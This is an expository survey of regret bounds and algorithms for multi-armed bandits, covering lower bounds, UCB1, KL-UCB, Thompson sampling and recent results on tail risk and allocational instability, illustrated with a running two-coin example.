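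If a player divides n plays equally among K arms, each arm gets only about n/K plays, so a gap of about √(K/n) between mean rewards may go undetected, and the regret is of order √(Kn). Garivier and colleagues give a proof that, for every rule, some set of arms with rewards between 0 and 1 produces a regret of at least √(Kn)/20 when n is at least K. The hard cases are coins that all land heads with probability 1/2, except for one with a slightly higher probability. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026) note in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* that MOSS, a rule from 2009, attains this order, so the best achievable worst-case regret grows as √(Kn).

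For two coins, statisticians have come much closer to the answer Robbins wanted. In *Some Remarks on the Two-Armed Bandit* (1968), Fabius and van Zwet calculated the exact best rules for up to four tosses. With three tosses, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 9/16, which occurs when the gap is 3/4. With four, it is 0.617, at a gap of 0.654. The four-toss rule is already odd. If the first coin gives a head and then a tail, the player should toss it again with probability 4/5 and otherwise try the other coin. Fabius and van Zwet found the algebra "distressingly complicated" for more than four tosses.

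Vogel studied the smallest achievable worst-case regret as n grows. He bounded it from above with the alternating rule and from below by a separate argument, and later work tightened the lower bound. Kolnogorov and colleagues put this regret between 0.612 and 0.752 times √(n/4) and report a refined factor of about 0.637, which they derive for normal rewards and extend to coins by processing tosses in batches. In Robbins's notation, φ(n) is therefore about 0.32/√n. For 10,000 tosses, the best rule loses about 32 heads on its worst pair of coins. Vogel's alternating rule loses about 38, on coins whose probabilities of heads are near 0.5 and differ by 0.019.

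### Knowledge that lowers the bound

The proof of the logarithmic bound changes the reward distribution of one arm and leaves the others the same. If the player knows something that links the arms, this altered problem may be impossible.

Suppose the player knows that one coin has probability 0.6 and the other 0.5, but not which is which. The only other possibility is that the coins are swapped, and tosses of either coin help to rule it out. The player can therefore learn by tossing the better coin, which adds no regret, so total regret can stay bounded as n grows. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, credit this observation to a 1984 paper by Lai and Robbins and give a simple rule. The player tosses the coin with the higher average if that average is above 0.55, halfway between the two known values. Otherwise, the player tosses both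 coins once.

The worse coin can be tossed on its own only while its average is above 0.55, and the chance of that falls exponentially with each toss of that coin. If the better coin has bad luck, it still gets tossed whenever neither average is above 0.55, so its average can recover. Rescaled for coin tosses, the guarantee is a regret of at most about 40 heads, however long the game lasts.

Bubeck and colleagues then asked what happens if the player knows only the gap or only the best mean. Knowing only the gap does not keep regret bounded as n grows. Suppose one arm always pays 0 and the other has normal rewards with variance 1 and a mean of either Δ or −Δ. The player can find out which only by playing the uncertain arm, and in at least one of the two cases the regret is at least ln(nΔ²/2)/(4Δ).

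Knowing the best mean helps more. If the player knows that the better coin has probability 0.6, the altered world in the proof, where B has 0.61, is impossible. Regret can stay bounded for each fixed pair of arms, but the bound can't be of order 1/Δ for every gap. Bubeck and colleagues show, again for normal rewards, that for any rule and any n there is a gap Δ at which regret is at least ln(n/139)/(2Δ).

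Graves and Lai published a general bound for linked arms in 1997. It considers every alternative world in which another arm is best and which can't be ruled out by playing the true best arm. Plays of the other arms must provide about ln n of evidence against each such world. Each arm contributes its number of plays times the divergence between its true distribution and its distribution in the alternative world. The lower bound is the smallest regret of any set of plays that meets all these requirements. A poor arm can be worth playing if it reveals enough about the others. *Unimodal Bandits without Smoothness* (2014) derives an evidence condition of this form for problems in which the mean reward rises to a single peak and then falls.

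### Rare but very large losses

Regret is an average, so a rule with low regret can still occasionally do very badly. Fan and Glynn (2023) show in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that, for normal rewards, if a rule attains the Lai–Robbins bound exactly, the probability that it loses more than x in a single game falls only about as fast as 1/x, for x up to a constant share of n.

The usual cause is early bad luck with the best arm. A rule that explores as little as possible stops playing an arm after a number of plays proportional to ln n, and the probability that the best arm does badly for that long is a power of 1/n. An inferior arm would need a number of lucky rewards proportional to n to look best throughout the game, which is exponentially unlikely.

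Coins are less risky than normal rewards. Suppose the better coin starts with nothing but tails. Each tail adds ln 2 to the evidence against the coin being as good as a 0.5 coin, so a rule that attains the bound drops it for most of the game after about ln n / ln 2 tails. For 10,000 tosses, that is about 13 tails in a row, which has a probability of about 7 in a million for the 0.6 coin. Fan and Glynn prove that for KL-UCB, which attains the bound, the probability of more than x plays of the worse coin falls roughly as x to the power −ln(0.4)/ln(0.5), or −1.32. The exponent approaches −1 as the two coins become more alike.

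Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to much wider classes of rewards. For rewards that take only finitely many values, their upper bound on the probability of a large loss matches the lower bound. They also show that the property behind the 1/x result for normal rewards does not hold for the class of all bounded rewards.

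The risk is greater if the player assumes the wrong family of reward distributions. Suppose rewards are normal and the player runs KL-UCB with an assumed variance of 1, but the true variance is 2. Fan and Glynn show that the expected number of plays of the worse of two arms then grows at least about as fast as √n instead of ln n. If the true variance is 4, it grows at least about as fast as n^(3/4). Coins have no separate variance to misjudge, but a player can wrongly assume that successive tosses are independent, and correlation between them can increase regret in a similar way.

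Increasing exploration by a factor of 1 + b makes the probability of a large loss fall at least about as fast as x^−(1+b). Fan and Glynn prove that any rule that guarantees this for every set of arms must multiply the Lai–Robbins term by at least the same factor. For the two coins, guaranteeing an exponent of −2 raises the minimum leading term from 45 heads to 90.

### Play counts that vary between runs

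An algorithm can also have low regret and still be unpredictable in how often it pulls each arm. Chen and Lu (2026), in *Bandit Allocational Instability*, ran Thompson sampling 20,000 times on two identical fair coins, with 5,000 tosses per run. Regret was zero because neither coin was worse, but the number of tosses of the first coin varied across runs over almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000.

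Chen and Lu prove that this is unavoidable for rules with low worst-case regret. They measure variation by the standard deviation of an arm's number of plays, taking the largest value over all sets of arms. For any rule whose worst-case regret grows more slowly than n, the product of this standard deviation and the worst-case regret is at least of order n^(3/2). A rule with the best possible worst-case regret, of order √n, must therefore have a standard deviation of order n for some set of arms. Reducing the largest standard deviation to order n^(3/4) requires a worst-case regret of at least order n^(3/4).

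The proof compares two identical arms with two that differ slightly. A rule that treats identical arms alike plays each one n/2 times on average over n rounds. To keep regret low, it must play an arm much less often once that arm is worse by even a small multiple of 1/√n. The player can't reliably distinguish such a gap from no gap, so even when the arms are identical, the rule sometimes plays one much less often, as if it were worse.

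Wang and colleagues prove the bound for finite n and show that its constant does not depend on the number of arms. When the worst-case regret is of order √(Kn), the standard deviation must be at least of order n/√K. They also give an adjustable rule that comes within a factor of about ln K of the best possible trade-off.

Reducing this variation takes more exploration than reducing the risk of a very large loss, which a constant factor of extra exploration can lower. Chen and Lu describe a platform that uses a bandit rule to decide whose work to show, where two equally good creators could get very different amounts of traffic by chance. The variation also makes the data harder to analyze afterwards, because the usual confidence intervals rely on an arm's average being approximately normal, which may fail when the number of plays is so unpredictable.

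## Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

Lai and Robbins also gave a rule that attains their lower bound. The rule uses each arm's *upper confidence bound*, a value that the arm's true mean is unlikely to exceed, given its rewards so far. An arm with a poor average but few plays might still be the best one, so its upper confidence bound is high.

### From a leader to an index

Under the rule Lai and Robbins proposed, the player compares each arm in turn with a leader, one arm per round. The leader is the arm with the highest average reward among those that have had at least a fixed share of all plays so far, so its average is reliable. If the upper confidence bound of the arm being compared is at least as high as the leader's average, the player plays that arm. Otherwise, the player plays the leader.

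The confidence bounds must meet two opposing requirements. The probability that the best arm's bound falls clearly below its true mean must shrink faster than 1/n, or the player might neglect that arm for too long. But an inferior arm's bound must drop below the best mean after about ln n / KL(arm, best arm) plays, the number required by the lower bound on regret. Each bound also rises with n even when its arm is not played, so the player eventually tries a neglected arm again.

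This rule compares only one arm at a time with the leader, so it is not an index rule. In *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Lai (1987) instead computes an upper confidence bound for every arm and plays the arm with the highest bound. For a coin tossed s times, the bound is the value q above its average at which s · KL(average, q) reaches about ln(n/s), where n is the horizon, which the player must know. The rule attains the Lai–Robbins bound, and under mild conditions on the prior it is also asymptotically optimal for a Bayesian. In *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ren and Zhang (2024) note that Chang and Lai approximated the Gittins index with a similar formula, also in 1987.

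*Sample mean based index policies by O(log n) regret* (Agrawal, 1995) constructs indices that depend on an arm's rewards only through their average and don't require knowing the horizon in advance. These indices are easier to compute, though some have a larger leading constant in their regret bound. All these guarantees are asymptotic in the number of plays.

### UCB1 and its guarantee

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, simplified one of Agrawal's rules and proved a bound that holds after any number of plays. Their rule, UCB1, plays each arm once and then always plays the arm with the highest value of

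average reward + √(2 ln t / s),

where t is the total number of plays so far and s is that arm's number of plays. The second term is the arm's margin. It shrinks when the player plays the arm and grows slowly when the player does not.

Because of the margin, the player returns to the better coin even if its first toss lands tails. Even if the worse coin lands heads five times in a row, its index is then 1 + 0.85 = 1.85, while the better coin's is 0 + 1.89 = 1.89, so the player chooses the better coin for the seventh toss.

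For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of UCB1 after n plays is at most

Σ 8 ln n / Δ_i + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_i,

where both sums run over the inferior arms. The proof counts how often the player chooses an inferior arm i. To be chosen, its index must be at least as high as the best arm's, and this requires at least one of three events:

- The best arm's average is below its true mean by at least its margin.
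- Arm i's average is above its true mean by at least its margin.
- Arm i's margin is more than half the gap Δ_i.

If none of these holds, the best arm's index is above its true mean. Arm i's index is below its true mean plus two margins, and that sum is no higher than the best arm's true mean. The best arm therefore has the higher index, so the player doesn't choose arm i.

Whether the margin is too wide depends only on the numbers of plays. It is too wide when 2√(2 ln t / s) > Δ_i, or equivalently when s < 8 ln t / Δ_i², so this can't happen once arm i has been played at least 8 ln n / Δ_i² times.

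The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality limits the probability of the other two events. For s rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is at least a above the true mean is at most e^(−2sa²), and the same bound holds for the chance that it is at least a below. When a equals the margin, 2sa² is 4 ln t, so the chance is at most t^(−4).

How often each arm has been played depends on earlier results, so we can't treat the play counts as fixed. Instead, we add up the probabilities for every possible pair of play counts. There are at most t² pairs at step t, each contributing at most 2t^(−4), so their total is at most 2/t², which sums to π²/3 over all t. The expected number of plays of arm i is therefore at most 8 ln n / Δ_i² + 1 + π²/3, and multiplying this by the gap Δ_i gives the arm's term in the theorem's regret bound.

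For the two coins and 10,000 tosses, the bound guarantees a regret of at most about 737, compared with 1,000 for always tossing the worse coin. With fewer than about 7,100 tosses, the bound is larger than the greatest possible regret.

### Closing the distance to the lower bound

The leading term of the Lai–Robbins bound for these coins is 45, about a sixteenth of 737. Little of the difference comes from UCB1's use of the gap instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)² by Pinsker's inequality. For these coins that lower bound is 0.02, and the true divergence is 0.0204.

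The factor of 16 comes from two doublings, each of which quadruples the number of plays. Proofs of this kind allow a margin as narrow as about √(ln t / (2s)), but UCB1 uses twice that. Its proof also requires the margin to shrink to half the gap, although an inferior arm normally drops behind once its margin is about equal to the gap. Ren and Zhang credit Bubeck with a sharper analysis in 2010 that replaces the 8 with a 2 for the same rule, which lowers the leading term for the coins from 737 to 184.

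The actual loss is probably smaller still. If both averages equal their true means, the two indices are equal at toss 10,000 when the worse coin has been tossed about 880 times. Its margin is then 0.145, the better coin's is 0.045, and the regret is about 88.

Auer and colleagues narrowed the gap with a second rule, UCB2, which plays the chosen arm for a block of turns that gets longer each time the player returns to that arm. A parameter α controls how quickly the blocks grow. Shrinking α brings the leading constant as close to 1/2 as desired, but it also makes an additive constant in the bound grow without limit. With α = 0.001, the value in their experiments, their formula gives an additive constant of more than two trillion, so the guarantee is useless for 10,000 tosses.

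Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, got a leading constant of 1/2 by changing only UCB1's margin, to √((ln t + 3 ln ln t) / (2s)). Their main rule, KL-UCB, replaces the margin with a direct measure of evidence. An arm's index is the largest q for which

s · KL(average, q) ≤ ln t + 3 ln ln t,

with KL calculated as for coins. The ln ln t term is there for the proof, and the authors recommend leaving it out in practice. Without it, a coin that has averaged 0.5 over 451 tosses has an index of 0.6 at toss 10,000. This is the same 451 as in the lower bound. UCB1 would give that coin an index of 0.70.

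KL-UCB attains the Lai–Robbins bound for coins. It barely improves on the retuned UCB1 when success probabilities are near 0.5, but helps much more when successes are rare. For arms that succeed 5% and 1% of the time, the divergence is 0.0247 and 2Δ² is only 0.0032, so KL-UCB's leading regret term is about an eighth of the retuned UCB1's. The guarantee also covers any other rewards between 0 and 1, because coin rewards are the most spread out in that range for a given mean, but it may not be the best possible for those other rewards. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) describes a version for rewards that take finitely many values.

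Garivier and Cappé called KL-UCB the first index rule to reach the lower bound for success-or-failure rewards. Lai's 1987 index had already done so for a known horizon, and its formula differs mainly in using ln(n/s) where KL-UCB uses ln t. As Ren and Zhang point out, early machine learning work on these rules did not cite Lai's paper.

Ren and Zhang also show that a regret bound can be close to the Lai–Robbins term when the number of plays is finite and known, for normal rewards with a known limit on their variance. For two arms with a standard deviation of 0.5 and means 0.1 apart, their bound after 10,000 plays is about 56, compared with a Lai–Robbins term of 46.

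### What UCB1 assumes

UCB1 needs rewards in a known range, which the player can rescale to [0, 1]. It uses no prior, discounting or horizon. Auer and colleagues note that rewards may be dependent across arms, since the proof bounds the probability of a large error in each arm's average separately and then adds these probabilities. One arm's successive rewards need not be independent either, as long as the expected next reward is the same regardless of that arm's past rewards.

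UCB1 works even when the arms are dependent, but it does not use that dependence to learn. Suppose the arms are two coins, and the player knows both probabilities of heads but not which coin has which. A strategy that uses this knowledge can keep its regret bounded. UCB1 ignores it and keeps returning to the worse coin, because its exploration bonus includes ln t, which has no upper limit. As a result, its regret also grows without limit.

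*MINTS* (Wang, 2026) gives a variant of Thompson sampling that learns from known links between arms. The player starts with a prior only on which arm is best. For each arm, the rule finds the highest likelihood of the observed rewards among all mean values that satisfy the known constraints and make that arm best. It then multiplies this likelihood by the arm's prior probability and picks an arm with probability proportional to the product.

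Suppose seven arms have means of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and normal rewards with variance 1. If the player knows nothing about how the means are arranged, the loss grows like 73 ln n, which matches the Lai–Robbins constant. If the player knows that the means rise to a single peak and then fall, only the peak's two neighbors contribute to the leading term, which drops to 40 ln n. Wang proves that these rates hold with probability 1 for the loss in a single game, but does not settle whether they hold for the expected loss.

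### The experiments of 2002

Auer and colleagues also studied a simpler rule, *ε-greedy*. With probability ε the player picks an arm at random, and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average. If ε stays at 0.1, random choices lose 50 heads over 10,000 tosses of the two coins, but 5,000 heads over a million. To get logarithmic regret, the player can reduce ε in proportion to 1/t. The proof requires the player to know a positive lower bound on the smallest gap in advance.

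They compared this decreasing version with UCB2 and another rule, UCB1-TUNED, on seven sets of success-or-failure arms, three with two arms and four with ten. Each game lasted 100,000 plays, and they averaged the results over 100 runs.

Decreasing ε-greedy did best on almost every problem when well tuned, but its performance usually fell off quickly otherwise. No single setting worked well on all seven problems. The researchers gave the rule the true gap and searched for a good value of its other parameter on each problem, which a player facing unknown arms couldn't do. Even then, it did less well on two of the ten-arm problems, because it spreads its random plays equally across all arms, including very poor ones.

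UCB1-TUNED came close to the well-tuned ε-greedy in most cases without needing to be tuned for each problem. It estimates each arm's variance and uses a narrower margin when the variance is low. The researchers could not prove a regret bound for it. Its margin is never more than √(ln t / (4s)), which is too narrow for Bubeck's proof to apply. In later simulations by Garivier and Cappé, KL-UCB outperformed UCB1-TUNED in several settings and was the only rule that always did better than basic UCB.

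### Guarantees for Thompson's rule

The proof for UCB1 relies on the best arm's index rarely being below that arm's true mean. It doesn't carry over to Thompson sampling, because a random draw from that arm's posterior is below the true mean about half the time, even after many plays.

*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) proves logarithmic regret another way. Once the worse of two coins has had enough tosses, the values Thompson sampling draws for it stay close to its true probability. The proof then considers how long the player waits between tosses of the better coin. If the better coin's draw has probability r of being higher, the player tosses the worse coin an average of 1/r − 1 times before returning to the better one.

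Suppose the worse coin's posterior draws are all close to 0.5 and the better coin, which lands heads with probability 0.6, has given five tails in five tosses. The better coin's posterior is Beta(1,6), which exceeds 0.5 with probability 1/64, so Thompson sampling tosses the worse coin an average of 63 times before trying the better one again. But the better coin starts with five tails only about once in 98 games, so this case adds less than one toss to the expected total. Each further tail roughly doubles the wait and multiplies the probability by 0.4, so each contribution is about 0.8 times the previous one and their sum is finite.

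For two arms, the resulting bound is of order ln n / Δ + 1/Δ³. For more arms, it is of order (Σ 1/Δ_i²)² ln n, which depends much more heavily on the gaps than UCB1's bound does. The constants are also large. In the two-arm proof, the bound on regret before the worse coin has had enough tosses is 24 ln n / Δ. For the running example, this is about 2,210 heads, more than twice the greatest possible loss.

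In *Thompson Sampling*, Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved that for success-or-failure arms the leading term of the method's regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound exactly. They first showed that the best arm is very unlikely to have been played fewer than t^b times by step t, for some b between 0 and 1 that depends on the arms. Its posterior is then narrow enough that its draws rarely fall far below the true mean, and the rest of the argument resembles the proof for KL-UCB. Their regret bound also includes a constant that depends on the arms, so it doesn't guarantee a regret near 45 at 10,000 tosses.

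Both proofs use uniform priors but treat the success probabilities as fixed and unknown. The guarantees therefore hold for every set of success-or-failure arms, whether or not a uniform prior describes the player's beliefs. Agrawal and Goyal extend theirs to any rewards between 0 and 1. After a reward of 0.7, for example, the player simulates a coin toss with a 0.7 probability of heads and updates the posterior with the result.

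### Rules that use only an arm's own history

Thompson sampling computes each arm's posterior from that arm's rewards alone, while UCB1 also uses the total number of plays. However, Thompson sampling redraws from every arm's posterior before each play. Gore and Kalyanakrishnan (2026) studied rules that use neither the total count nor repeated draws. Such a rule computes an arm's index only from that arm's history, possibly with some randomness, and updates it only when the player plays that arm. Their paper, *Local Indices Are Not Enough*, proves that no such rule achieves logarithmic regret on every problem, or even regret bounded by a fixed power of ln n.

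To see why, add a third coin with probability 0.7 to the coins with 0.6 and 0.5. Tossing the new coin doesn't change the other two coins' indices. If the player deletes its tosses from the record, what remains is exactly the game that the rule would have played with the other two coins alone. (The proof also handles ties.)

Suppose the rule had logarithmic regret in both games. In the three-coin game, the 0.6 and 0.5 coins would together get a number of tosses proportional to ln n. The 0.6 coin is the better of the two, so the 0.5 coin would get a number of those tosses proportional only to ln(ln n). But by the Lai–Robbins bound, the 0.5 coin must get at least about ln n / KL(0.5, 0.7) tosses. Both can't be true for large n, so the rule can't have logarithmic regret in both games.

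The conflict can take a very long time to appear. If a rule matched the leading Lai–Robbins terms in both games, it would take about 80 trillion total tosses before the 0.5 coin had fewer than the required number.

The Gittins index belongs to this class because it depends only on an arm's posterior and the fixed discount factor. Its optimality doesn't contradict the theorem because it concerns discounted rewards, and a player who follows the index may abandon the best arm forever. UCB1 and KL-UCB are outside the class because an idle arm's index rises with the total number of plays. Thompson sampling is also outside it because the player draws a new sample for every arm at every step, which gives an idle arm repeated chances to be played. If the player kept each arm's sample until that arm was next played, the theorem would apply.

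Rules in the class can still do fairly well. One of them uses the index −(1 − average) · ln s, which falls as an arm gets more plays. On the two coins, it tosses the worse one at most roughly n^0.8 times. Replacing ln s with a function that grows more slowly can make regret grow more slowly than any power of n. Gore and Kalyanakrishnan leave open how slowly regret can grow. They also show that Thompson sampling keeps its logarithmic regret with a finite number of random bits per draw, if that number grows faster than the arm's number of plays. It is unknown whether a suitable index could work with only one random bit per arm at each step.
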